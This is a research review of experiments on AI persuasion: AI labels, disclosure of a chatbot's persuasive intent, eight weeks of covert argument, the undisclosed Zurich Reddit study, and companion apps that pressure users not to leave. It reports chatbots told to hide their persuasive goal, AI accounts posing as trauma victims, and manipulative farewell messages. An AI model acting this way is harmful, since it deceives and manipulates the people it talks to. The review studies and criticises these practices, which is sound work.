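Some of the differences in impressions may have little to do with whom people believe they are talking to. When the computer and the human partner looked different, people liked the computer less by 0.54 standard deviations, but when they looked the same, the gap was only 0.06 and could have been due to chance. In studies where people only imagined an interaction, they rated computers 0.71 lower on qualities such as empathy and rapport, whereas studies of live interactions found no clear difference. Surveys that ask people how they would feel about advice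 from an AI may therefore exaggerate their resistance to it.

Customers show a similar gap between what they think of a machine and how they respond to it. *Automated Versus Human Agents* (Gelbrich, Roschk and colleagues, 2026) combined 943 results from 327 studies of robots, chatbots and algorithms in marketing roles. Customers tended to judge automated agents less favourably than human staff, but chose them and bought from them about as often. A purchase is better evidence of influence than a rating, although a customer who buys from a chatbot may have wanted the product anyway.

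### The same AI under different names

Nearly all this evidence predates chatbots that can argue well. With a language model, researchers can give every participant an equally fluent partner and change only what they tell participants about it.

*AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* (Dolan, 2025) describes an experiment by Esther Boissin and colleagues in which 955 people each discussed a belief that most experts would reject. GPT-4o argued against the belief for two rounds. The researchers told some participants they were talking to an AI and others that it was an "expert", and gave half of the conversations a more humanlike tone. Confidence fell by about 12 points out of 100 for conspiracy theories and about 6 for other unsupported beliefs, such as unconventional ideas about disease. Neither what participants were told nor the tone made a measurable difference to these drops.

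Boissin concludes that people respond to the quality of the arguments, not to who presents them. That seems broadly right for beliefs of this kind, but the test was weaker than it looks because only 45% of the "expert" group described their partner as human afterwards. If believing in a human partner changed the result by 4 points, and nobody in the AI group had that belief, the groups would differ by only 0.45 × 4 = 1.8 points, which would be much harder to detect. Results were similar among the people who thought they had talked to a human, but those people weren't a random selection.

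The word "expert" also leads people to expect more knowledge. If people trust experts more but trust humans less than machines to be impartial, the two effects could cancel out. A description such as "another participant" would avoid this problem.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested whether AI labels, which the law increasingly requires, change how much a chatbot persuades people. Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has obliged providers to make sure people know when they are talking to an AI. In the last week of July, 1,500 people in the UK chatted with GPT-5.6 about one of 60 policies, chosen because AI had been fairly persuasive on them in earlier research. One group saw no label, and another saw a card with the EU's "AI-generated" label before the chat and a banner throughout it. Opinions moved 12.6 points towards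 the chatbot's position without the label and 13.1 points with it. The researchers could rule out the label having an effect of more than 3.7 points in either direction.

Of the participants who saw the label, 97.8% remembered it, but nearly three in ten of those who saw no label wrongly remembered seeing one. In every group, 98–99% said they had been talking to an AI, so the label gave participants no new information. The experiment is therefore good evidence about labels on chatbots that people have sought out or can easily recognise, but poor evidence about what happens when people learn that a partner they believed was human is an AI.

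Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cite research by Gallegos and colleagues in which labelling written messages as AI-generated didn't make them less persuasive either, although a label should be more informative there because readers have fewer clues to the author. Walsh (2025) reports in *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* that Robb Willer and colleagues instead left the author unnamed and varied whether AI or people wrote the messages, which were about policies such as a carbon tax and gun control. The AI and human messages had similar effects on opinion.

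### Arguing back less

Some experiments have found that people are more open to an AI than to a person. In studies by Geoff Tomaino and S. Jung, participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some believed their partner was an AI and others believed it was another participant, but a language model wrote all the replies and argued against each person's initial position. Tomaino (2026) reports in *From People to Prompts* that people argued less with a partner they believed to be an AI and were persuaded more by it.

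The proposed explanation is that people see little point in arguing with something that can't change its mind. In pilot studies, participants rated AI as harder to persuade than a human. Many thought it couldn't really hold an opinion, or that its position was fixed in its code. When another person disagrees with us, we often want to persuade them as well as defend ourselves, and preparing a reply keeps us thinking about our own reasons. The desire to persuade is weaker when we are talking to an AI.

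This would count against the claim that apparent agency increases influence, because a partner that seems to have a mind of its own gives people somebody to argue with, and arguing may protect their opinion. The belief that an AI can't be persuaded is also at least partly mistaken. In the debates that Jiang and colleagues studied, GPT-4o's stated position changed much more than the human participants' opinions did.

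The researchers assigned the description of the partner, so it can explain why one group ended up more persuaded, but they did not assign how much people argued. Someone who finds the other side's case convincing will have fewer objections to type, so less arguing could be a result of persuasion as well as a cause. An experiment could test Tomaino's explanation by telling everyone that their partner is an AI, but telling only half of them that it will change its position if given a good argument. If Tomaino is right, that half should argue more and be persuaded less.

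Louise Lu, Zakary Tormala and Adam Duhachek found that people were more open to AI than to a person even when the message was fixed and nobody could argue back. Participants read a case against their own view on a policy, and the researchers told some that an AI had written it and others that a person had. In the first two of the four experiments Walsh describes, people were more receptive to the opposing view when they thought it came from an AI. In the third they were more willing to share it and look for more information, and in the fourth they felt less animosity towards the other side.

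The reasons were different here. People thought an AI was better informed, less biased and less intent on persuading them than a human opponent. This resembles the machine heuristic. But people can be willing to hear an argument without accepting it, so these outcomes don't show that anyone changed their opinion.

Whether people are more easily persuaded by "an AI" than by "a human" probably depends on which human they have in mind. This is one likely reason the AI label helped in these studies but made no difference in Boissin's. Lu and colleagues compared the AI with a person from the other side of a political dispute, whom readers could easily dismiss as biased, and Tomaino and Jung compared it with an ordinary participant. Boissin's team compared it with an expert. Few people would expect to out-argue an expert on vaccines or the moon landings, so they may have held back from arguing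 with either partner.

### Learning that the AI is trying to persuade

A third group in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment saw the same AI label plus a description of the chatbot's goal. The description quoted the chatbot's actual instructions, including which side to take, to persuade with facts and evidence, and to hide that it was trying to persuade. The chatbot was identical for everyone, and its software had no information about what each person had been told about it.

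Opinions in this group moved 6.3 points, about half as far as in the other two groups. That was 6.8 points less than in the group that saw only the AI label (confidence interval 4.4 to 9.3). The estimated effect was in the same direction for all 60 policies, although the statistical model makes such consistency more likely.

The estimate that disclosure cut the effect by about half may be slightly too low. Every participant talked with the persuasive chatbot, so we can't tell how far opinions would have moved between the first and second answers without it. If two points of each shift had nothing to do with persuasion, disclosure would have cut the persuasive effect by 59%, from 10.6 points to 4.3.

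The other answers fit the theory of persuasion knowledge well. On seven-point scales, people who had read the instructions were more aware that somebody had tried to persuade them (by 0.71 points), found the conversation more manipulative (0.62) and reported more counterarguing (0.49). They also rated the chatbot about five points colder out of 100. The disclosure seems to have made them more critical but not detectably angrier. They wrote slightly more messages than people who had seen no label, so they didn't escape persuasion by leaving early.

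Together with Tomaino's account, this makes counterarguing a good candidate for the mechanism. People counterargued less and were persuaded more when their partner was described as an AI, and the reverse happened when the AI's purpose was revealed. But participants reported their counterarguing after giving their final opinion, and people who have just resisted an argument may remember objecting to it more.

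Even the groups without the disclosure had some idea of the chatbot's purpose, because the researchers presented the conversation as outreach from "a campaign promoting this policy". Vaguely knowing that a campaign is involved evidently protects people less than reading the chatbot's instructions. It is unclear which part of the instructions put people on guard. The order to hide the goal may have mattered most, because it suggests bad faith. An honest campaign would have no such order to disclose, and a card that said only "This chatbot will try to persuade you to support the policy" might have had a much smaller effect.

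The disclosure also led people to find the campaign's methods less acceptable and to support stronger penalties against it. The plain AI label had neither effect. Campaigns therefore have a reason to prefer the plain label, which the law already requires.

All these outcomes are attitudes. The closest evidence on behaviour comes from the bookshop experiment by Salvi and colleagues, in which a warning and "Sponsored" labels reduced choices of sponsored books by only about a tenth. People may have had less reason to resist, since a reader who likes the sound of a novel may not care that somebody paid to promote it.

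### Human, mindful or out to persuade

A chatbot can seem "like somebody" in at least three ways. People may believe that it is human, that it has a mind, or that it wants to persuade them. These beliefs often occur together, but not always, and they seem to affect the chatbot's influence in different ways.

In the invented campaign to save a wood, the campaigner was human, had a mind and wanted a signature, while the automatic archive had none of these qualities. If the campaigner had won more signatures in a real experiment, nobody could have said which quality was responsible. Changing "campaigner" to "an AI that wants your signature" would have kept the intent and removed the human.

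Believing that a partner is human seems to make little difference to how persuasive people find an argument, and the few clear differences favour partners believed to be AI. There is less evidence about requests. People may find it harder to refuse a request when they think a person is waiting for an answer. That awkwardness would matter less in the language-model experiments above, which measured beliefs, attitudes and openness to arguments.

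Perceived mind is harder to assess because these experiments didn't vary it by itself. The synthesis by Zhou and colleagues offers an indirect test. People thought computer partners were much less capable of acting intentionally than humans, yet aligned themselves with both about equally. This suggests that people can follow a partner's lead without thinking it has much of a mind, but the two averages come from mostly different studies. The comparison also covers only one part of perceived mind, the ability to act intentionally. An AI that seemed able to suffer might have more influence when it pleaded for something, whatever people thought of its ability to plan.

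A particular belief about a mind can matter more than the general impression that there is one. Tomaino's participants presumably credited a chatbot with knowledge and reasoning, but they doubted that it could be persuaded. An AI that seemed more open-minded might be more pleasant to talk to but also provoke more counterarguments.

Persuasive intent has the clearest effect, and it counts against the rival hypothesis. Apparent agency by definition involves aims, but people resisted more when they learned what the aims were. However, the aims in that experiment belonged more to the campaign than to the chatbot, and people can resist a program because of what they think its owners want without deciding whether the program itself wants anything. A friendly chatbot with no obvious agenda might therefore persuade people more than either a plain information page or a chatbot that openly argues for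 a cause, but nobody has compared all three using the same words.

### Ratings of humanness

Many researchers measure apparent agency by asking participants how human a chatbot seemed, then check whether those who gave higher ratings were more persuaded. These ratings measure impressions, which can differ from beliefs about what the chatbot is. Almost everyone in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment knew the chatbot was an AI, for example, but some could still have found it more like a person than others did.

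The questions also vary a good deal. Some researchers follow Gray and colleagues in separating agency from experience. In *Human nature in a virtual world*, for example, 213 people created 417 avatars and rated each on both dimensions. Others ask a single question that combines everything from warmth to typing speed. The constrained AI, which replied more slowly and briefly, seemed more human but persuaded people less.

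*LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* describes Talk2AI, one of the larger studies to collect such ratings. Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues (2026) had 770 Italian adults talk with one of four language models once a week for four weeks. Each participant kept to one topic, which was climate change, health misinformation or anxiety about mathematics. After each conversation, participants used sliders to rate how much it had resembled talking to a human and how much it had changed their views. They also said how they would divide €100 between themselves and a relevant charity.

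People who trusted language models more rated the chatbot as more human and also reported more opinion change. These results don't show that seeming human makes an AI persuasive. Carrillo and colleagues did not test whether humanness predicted opinion change, and trust could explain a link between the two. Suppose everyone with high trust rates the chatbot's humanness at 70 and their own change of opinion at 50, while everyone with low trust answers 30 and 20. The two ratings would be strongly correlated across the sample, even though making the chatbot seem more human might change nobody's opinion.

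The humanness ratings also seem to depend as much on the person as on the chatbot, since some people apparently find any chatbot fairly human while others never do. One statistical model explained 21% of the variation in ratings using people's characteristics, the topic, the AI model and features of the conversations. This rose to 64% when the model also allowed for each participant's general tendency to give high or low ratings.

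Talk2AI didn't measure persuasion directly either. It had no control group, the €100 was imaginary, and participants reported their own changes of opinion. Carrillo and colleagues recognise that these reports may reflect a feeling of having been influenced more than a lasting change of view. Participants mostly remained as convinced of their original arguments from one week to the next. Some kinds of people reported more influence than others, but that doesn't show that everyone else is immune, so the title's claim that language models can persuade *only* susceptible people is much too strong.

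Experiments that add humanlike cues avoid the problem of trust, because the researchers decide who sees the cues. Carrillo and colleagues cite a 2025 meta-analysis by S. H. Klein, who found that such cues in text chatbots slightly increase people's social responses. The cues affected impressions, rapport and trust more than behaviour.

*Mobile Health Interventions* describes an experiment in which Lee and Nass showed students the opinions of up to four fictional participants, presented as a text box, a stick figure with a speech bubble or a fully animated character. The students conformed most to the text box, although they rated the animated character as the most trustworthy, competent and socially attractive.

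## Long exposure and real-world use

Most of the experiments above paid people to have one conversation on a topic the researchers had chosen. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, note that most research on AI persuasion relies on this kind of "enforced exposure". This could lead researchers to overestimate chatbots' influence, because in ordinary life a chatbot needs someone's attention before it can persuade them. It could also lead them to underestimate that influence, because people may trust a chatbot they have used for months more than one they started using ten minutes ago, and it can return to the same argument many times.

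### Eight weeks of covert argument

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested both possibilities. They built a general-purpose chatbot and recruited registered voters in three US states to use it. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against the user's view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. It could do so at most once per conversation, and only when there was a natural opening. The other two groups used the same chatbot without the instructions. At the end, one of these groups had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view, while everyone else chatted about autumn.

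Eight weeks of covert argument moved support for a basic income of $1,500 a month by about 1 percentage point in the intended direction (confidence interval −1.6 to 3.7). A single open conversation moved it by 21 points (17 to 25). On a more precise scale combining three questions, the effect was 0.034 standard deviations for the covert argument and 0.36 for the open conversation.

One reason for the gap is that the subject seldom came up. The chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of the group's conversations, although the researchers had picked a topic linked to jobs, money and AI. After five weeks, two-thirds of the group hadn't encountered it. The researchers then added suggested topics and an economic news story to everyone's home screen, but 40% of the group still never encountered the argument.

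The rarity of the argument explains only part of the gap, however. The hidden instructions raised the share of people who encountered the argument by 51 percentage points. If the instructions affected only those people, the effect on them was 0.034 / 0.51, or about 0.07 standard deviations, which is a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. The argument they encountered was mostly an aside, with a median of 54 words about basic income per covert conversation, compared with 212 in the open one.

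The timing also favoured the open conversation, because people answered the questions straight after it, whereas a covert remark might have been weeks old. Velez and colleagues dropped a planned follow-up survey, so nobody knows how much of the 21 points lasted. If it faded as much as the AI's effect did in the British follow-up described earlier, only about 3 points would remain after several months, and the gap would be much smaller.

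Secrecy probably doesn't explain the chatbot's small influence in the main experiment. Before that experiment, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which had hidden instructions either to present it favourably or to give a balanced view. The favourable version moved attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations relative to the balanced one, and a difference of 0.10 remained three weeks later. So a covert instruction can change attitudes when people spend a whole conversation on the subject. In the main experiment, everyone had a chatbot for twelve weeks, but being responsive and familiar gave it little influence when it hardly argued.

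Users of the covert chatbot rated it as slightly more biased and more intent on persuading them, by 0.12 and 0.13 points on five-point scales, and were slightly less willing to recommend it, but they used it just as much. A determined company could go further than this experiment did, for instance by training a model to persuade instead of adding a paragraph to its instructions. But few Americans have firm views on basic income, so a covert campaign about abortion or a presidential candidate would probably achieve less.

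### An undisclosed experiment on Reddit

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich tested AI persuasion on users of r/ChangeMyView who didn't know they were in an experiment. On this Reddit forum, people post an opinion for others to argue against and award a "delta" to any comment that shifts their view. The team's preliminary abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes how they randomly assigned each post to one of three kinds of AI comment. The first kind was based only on the post. The second also used the poster's age, gender, politics and other details, which another AI had guessed from their posting history. The third came from a model trained on comments that had earned deltas.

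The first two kinds of AI comment earned deltas 17% and 18% of the time, and the third 9%. Comments by human users earned them 3% of the time. The AI versions were randomly assigned, which supports comparing them with one another. Personal details had no clear benefit, and imitating the forum's successful comments seems to have made the AI less persuasive. Random assignment doesn't support the comparison with humans, because they chose which posts to answer. They also may have spent thirty seconds on a reply, while the AI system wrote 16 drafts for each post, picked the best, and skipped posts that required knowledge of recent events.

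The numbers have other weaknesses. The team commented on 1,061 posts but analysed only 478, because it discarded posts that had since disappeared. If none of the discarded posts had produced a delta, the 17% would be about 8%. The Decoder gives totals of 1,783 comments and 137 deltas, also about 8%, though it isn't clear how those totals relate to the figures in the abstract. A delta is also a weak measure of changed belief, because it is awarded publicly on a forum for people who want to be challenged, and the abstract describes no later check on what the posters believed.

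The experiment is also better evidence about single replies written for one reader than about conversation. In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) analysed 1,532 of the AI comments, which Reddit allowed the forum's moderators to release. These appeared in 1,515 different threads, so the accounts rarely came back to continue an argument.

The Zurich experiment might have been a good test of apparent agency, because its accounts posed as people with particular lives. Jaidka and Ahmed found a first-person claim to an identity, such as a profession or a traumatic experience, in 43% of the comments. But the Zurich team didn't vary these claims, so the effect of the claims is unknown. An experiment in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) gives some reason to doubt that posing as human helps. A chatbot that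 said it was a person and one that said it was an AI changed views on immigration equally, with a margin of error of about 0.06 points on a five-point scale. Still, claiming to be human is a much weaker appeal than claiming to have survived the thing under discussion.

The ethical failure was serious. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. Nobody on the forum had consented, and its rules banned AI comments. The researchers replied that disclosure would have made the study impossible and that they had checked every comment for harm, though they evidently approved comments from the invented rape victim. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning but called the risks minimal and declined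 to block publication. The team scrapped the study after the backlash, so the evidence consists of preliminary figures and the released comments.

### How many people will talk politics with a chatbot

People on r/ChangeMyView had asked for an argument. To see how many other people would agree to have one, Chen and colleagues ran advertisements on Meta's social networks inviting people to talk with their chatbot. One advertisement offered $1 for taking part and reached 8,253 people, of whom 102 (1.2%) typed at least one message to the chatbot and 73 (0.9%) typed two or more. Another offered no payment, cost about $200 to run and produced 55 conversations.

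Felix Simon, who studies the effects of AI on society, argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026) that several obstacles limit what persuasive AI can achieve. Getting someone's attention is hard, and changing a view they already hold is harder. The advertising figures support the point about attention, but only for reaching people through advertisements. Few people respond to any online advertisement, and their response to an invitation from a stranger's chatbot is weak evidence of what they discuss with an assistant they already use.

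About 0.7% of conversations on the platform built by Velez and colleagues concerned the 2026 midterm elections, which were only weeks away. They also cite figures from Anthropic, Claude's developer, for one week in September 2026. Elections or voting came up in about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude, and politics, policy and social issues in general came up in about 6%. These are shares of conversations, not of people. At 0.5%, someone who has 200 conversations in a year would discuss elections about once, which gives a chatbot an opportunity to persuade them but little sustained influence.

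The cost of getting attention can decide whether a persuasive chatbot is worth using. Chen and colleagues estimate that a campaign would pay $48 to $74 for each vote it gained through a chatbot, compared with $100 through video advertisements. The comparison depends heavily on their assumption that the chatbot would keep all of its effect in the real world, while advertisements would keep only 1% of the effect measured in a survey. The 1% was the lowest estimate from the 12 experts they asked. With the median estimate of 14%, advertisements would cost about $7 per vote.

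### Why missing evidence is hard to interpret

In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, written for the research organisation Forethought, Linch (2026) argues that if AI were a powerful persuader, one might expect to see more signs of it by now. Linch defines persuasion broadly, including mass campaigns, relationship-building and deception, and guesses that current AI's ability falls somewhere between that of an average person and an average professional. Lab experiments alone would suggest a higher estimate, but Linch gives more weight to how little influence seems to have appeared outside them.

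How much weight the lack of reports deserves depends on how likely we would be to hear anything. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a covert campaign is under way. Finding no sign of it should lower their estimate to 9% if such a campaign would have a 90% chance of being discovered, but only to 44% if it would have a 20% chance.

The chance may often be low. According to the Zurich team's abstract, no user suggested in four months that an AI might have written the comments. The eight-week experiment needed thousands of people and a control group to find its small effect, and an outside observer would have had neither. Cases that do come to light may also be unusually clumsy. In May 2025, for example, the chatbot Grok was easy to catch because it brought up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about baseball.

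Velez and colleagues are more optimistic about detection, at least for chatbots that anyone can use. Auditors could repeatedly ask a chatbot the same questions and look for sudden changes in the political slant of its answers. That wouldn't catch accounts posing as people on forums or in private messages, because auditors don't know which accounts to question.

The lack of evidence is therefore a better argument against large effects than against small ones. If AI were moving millions of voters by 20 points, polls would probably show it. A one-point effect could decide a close election and be impossible to distinguish from ordinary politics. Linch also points out that experiments may understate what AI can do, since ethical researchers won't let it lie as freely as a real manipulator would. The Reddit accounts are an uncomfortable example of AI being used to deceive people.

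### Four weeks with a chatbot

Apparent agency should matter most when people have a relationship with a chatbot. Researchers have mostly studied whether people become attached to chatbots and how long they spend with them. Neither measures persuasion, since someone can be attached to a chatbot without sharing its opinions, or take its advice without being attached to it.

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks, and randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice. Participants averaged 4.4 minutes a day with text, 5.6 with the neutral voice and 6.2 with the engaging one. Because of the random assignment, the mode of conversation almost certainly caused these differences, though speaking may simply take longer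 than typing.

The results on attachment are harder to interpret. Among people who spent the same amount of time with the chatbot, voice users were slightly less lonely and less emotionally dependent on it than text users. But comparing people by time spent loses some of the benefit of random assignment. Someone who talked to the engaging voice for six minutes a day was about average, but someone who typed for that long was unusually keen, so the text users in such a comparison may have been more dependent because they were keener.

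People who used the chatbot for longer each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable at the end of the trial, even after accounting for differences at the start. This is a correlation, and a bad month could cause both loneliness and long chats. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether using one made people more or less lonely overall.

The voice chatbots differed from the text chatbot in empathy as well as sound. By an automated count, 47% of the text chatbot's messages were empathetic, compared with 43% for the engaging voice and 29% for the neutral one. A more realistic medium can therefore come with a less empathetic chatbot, and this trial can't separate the effects of realism and empathy.

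### Making an AI seek a relationship

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), at Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, varied the partner's warmth more directly in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They identified a pattern in a language model's internal activity that goes with seeking a relationship, then added or subtracted it at different strengths to make five versions of the model. The warmest joked, expressed emotions, claimed to have had experiences and showed an interest in the user's life, while the coldest was formal and distant. This comes close to varying apparent agency while holding realism and interactivity constant.

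The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk with one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The table compares the relationship-seeking versions with the relationship-avoiding ones, in points out of 100.

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Seeing the AI as a friend more than a tool | +14.5 |
| Feeling that AI seems conscious | +11.0 |
| Feeling understood by the AI | +10.3 |
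| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 |
| Wanting AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Believing that AI really is conscious | +4.9 |
| Relying on the AI, including acting on its advice | +2.7 |

People were randomly assigned to versions of the AI, so these are effects of its manner. Most of them concern attachment, except the belief that AI is conscious, which is a real change of opinion about the world. But the AI's own behaviour seemed to be evidence for that belief, so the result doesn't show that a friendly AI would be better at changing someone's mind about taxes. Reliance, the measure closest to influence over what people do, showed the smallest difference. It was also self-reported and combined acting on advice with wanting to discuss problems.

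Attachment peaked with a moderately relationship-seeking version and was lower with the most relationship-seeking one, a pattern Kirk and colleagues compare to the uncanny valley. Relationship-seeking versions were 11 points more engaging than the others in the first session but only 4 points more by the twentieth, which roughly fits Heyselaar's novelty explanation. Sadness at parting, however, rose over the month, mostly in the final week, when people were about to lose access.

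In a separate trial, 1,506 people had a single conversation and were questioned again a month later. Their beliefs about AI consciousness did not differ detectably between the warm and cold versions. An effect may require repeated conversations, or one conversation may have had an effect that faded before anyone measured it. The researchers didn't assign people at random between the two trials, so comparisons between the trials are less reliable than comparisons within each.

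For a measure that didn't rely on self-reports, the researchers let participants spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI. In the four-week trial, 44% of participants did so, but the relationship-seeking versions as a group got no more goodbyes than the relationship-avoiding ones. A month of conversations with a warm AI also had no detectable effect on emotional or social health compared with a month of conversations with a cold one.

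### Apps that discourage people from leaving

A company that earns money from the time people spend on its app can also use a goodbye to try to keep them there. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined six apps that offer chatbots as friends, partners or sources of support. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged a few messages with each chatbot and then said it was leaving. In five of the apps, an average of 37% of the replies used guilt, teasing or some other emotional pressure to keep the user there, ranging from 14% in Chai to 59% in PolyBuzz. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, never did so. Because the user was simulated, this audit doesn't show how such replies affect real people.

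The researchers had 1,161 Americans chat with a companion chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The chatbot replied with either a polite goodbye or one of five manipulative messages, assigned at random.

| Reply to the farewell | Extra time spent (seconds) | Extra messages sent |
|---|---|---|
| Polite goodbye | 16 | 0.2 |
| Saying that it needs the user | 42 | 0.9 |
| Protesting that the user is leaving too soon | 43 | 1.0 |
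| Demanding an answer | 55 | 1.5 |
| Pretending to grab the user's arm | 63 | 1.6 |
| Hinting that it has one more thing to say | 98 | 3.6 |

All five manipulative messages kept people longer than the polite goodbye did. The plea "I exist solely for you" was the least effective, although it was the strongest claim to have feelings. The hint worked best, and people's ratings suggest that it worked by making them curious. Anger seemed to explain some of the extra messages in every manipulative group, while guilt and enjoyment explained none. These explanations are less certain than the effects on time, because the researchers measured the emotions but did not assign them. Guilt might matter more after months with a companion than after 15 minutes.

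People who stay longer in a chat haven't necessarily changed their minds about leaving. The researchers read 250 conversations in which people kept talking after a manipulative reply. In three-quarters of them, the person said again that they were leaving. About 43% answered politely, some even reassuring the chatbot, so the courtesy towards computers that Reeves and Nass reported may persist in chats like these. But the tactics mostly delayed people by a minute or so, and in a further experiment they made people more inclined to stop using the app.

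### Reports of serious harm

The worst reported harms are much more serious than a delayed goodbye. Kirk and colleagues mention lawsuits that followed the deaths of young users, and De Freitas and colleagues mention legal disputes involving the companion apps Character.ai and Chai. They also cite research in which a small share of companion users disclosed a mental health crisis, and the chatbots often gave inadequate or potentially harmful replies.

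The claims in a lawsuit are allegations, and even a complete record of the messages can show only what a chatbot told someone and when, not what would have happened without it. A person may turn to a chatbot because they are already in crisis. Cause and effect are somewhat easier to establish when a company changes an app for everyone at once. After Replika removed its erotic roleplay feature, users reported reactions resembling grief. They hadn't chosen when the feature was removed, so it is hard to argue that some earlier distress caused both the removal and the reaction. These reports are good evidence of attachment, but not that the chatbot had changed anyone's beliefs.

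Trials can't settle the question of rare harms either. If a chatbot seriously harmed one user in 10,000, a trial the size of the four-week British one would have only about an 18% chance of including at least one case. At that rate, 10,000 out of 100 million users would be seriously harmed.

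## What tests of AI persuasion risk measure

Trials can miss rare harms, but AI companies still have to decide what to check before they release a model. Several publish safety frameworks, which list the dangers they test for and what they will do if a model becomes capable of causing them. In 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from its list and Google added it to its own. The two companies disagree about whether testing before release is the right way to deal with persuasion.

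### Scoring single arguments

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, tracked persuasion as one of four risks, alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and model autonomy. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, quotes the framework's description of the most serious level of persuasion risk. A model would reach that level if its content, possibly interactive, could get almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests.

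In OpenAI's ChangeMyView test, models wrote replies to posts from the Reddit forum of that name, and human raters scored how persuasive these seemed alongside replies written by Reddit users. Linch reports that GPT-4o scored at about the 78th percentile of the human replies. The model never had to answer an objection, so the test did not measure the effect of interaction. It also did not measure whether the replies changed anyone's mind or behaviour.

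This kind of test is cheap and easy to repeat with each new model. But percentiles are a poor way to compare very strong persuaders. A model whose replies improved from two standard deviations above the human average to three would rise only from about the 98th percentile to the 99.9th.

The test may also have understated what GPT-4o could do. Linch points out that the University of Zurich's undisclosed AI accounts reached the 98th percentile on the real forum. The two percentiles aren't on the same scale, because the test ranked arguments by raters' scores, while the Zurich figure ranks accounts by how often users said their view had shifted. The Zurich system also picked the best of 16 drafts and could invent a life story to go with it.

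In 2024, Esin Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic published a test that also used single written arguments but measured attitudes. People rated their agreement with a claim before and after reading an argument for it, and Claude 3's arguments changed their ratings about as much as human writers' did. In its Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024, Anthropic acknowledged the risks of highly persuasive models but left them out of its commitments, on the grounds that nobody understood them well enough yet.

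### OpenAI's change of approach

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says the company will track a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new and either instantaneous or irreversible. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three categories: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. OpenAI no longer tracks persuasion and instead relies on its Model Spec (its rules for how models should behave), restrictions on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations into misuse.

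OpenAI has since brought persuasion back in a different document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with European and Californian rules. The framework lists harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks, with influence operations and election interference as examples. It sets out tiers of increasingly dangerous abilities for the other three risks but not for manipulation, because OpenAI considers its approach to manipulation exploratory and thinks that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. In August 2026, OpenAI was preparing another version of the Preparedness Framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

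### Google's comparison of chat with flashcards

Google DeepMind (2025) introduced a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025. Under the current wording in Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" in a way that can reasonably be expected to cause severe harm. The definition does not quantify "substantially", and Google calls the threshold exploratory.

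Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes a test of the model's ability to persuade 610 people in the UK. Some had a text conversation with a chatbot that tried to persuade them and could use manipulative techniques from a list. The others saw flashcards with common arguments on the same topic. Google recorded changes in opinion and whether people would donate to a related cause or sign a petition. The chatbots influenced people more than the flashcards did on most measures, but Gemini 3 Pro was not detectably more persuasive than its predecessor, and Google judged the results to be well below its alert threshold.

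The comparison between models was not very sensitive. Even if each model had talked with all 421 people in the chatbot groups, the margin of error on the difference between two models would have been about 7 percentage points for a yes-or-no outcome near 50%. A gain of that size from one model to the next would matter a great deal in an election.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) used the same method on a much larger scale, with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants either talked with Gemini 3 Pro for at least five turns or flipped over cards containing one-sided information. The topics were public policy, investments and food supplements. The behavioural measures included signing a petition, investing a bonus payment and giving up part of a bonus to try a supplement. The organisations, funds and supplements were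 fictional, and the researchers told participants this afterwards.

The chatbot had more effect on attitudes than on behaviour. It changed opinions on policy and investments more than the cards did, but it had more effect than the cards on only two of the six behavioural measures, petition signing and investing the bonus. It had no detectable effect on behaviour in the supplements test. When the researchers gave it a goal without telling it to manipulate, it was worse than the cards at strengthening people's existing preferences.

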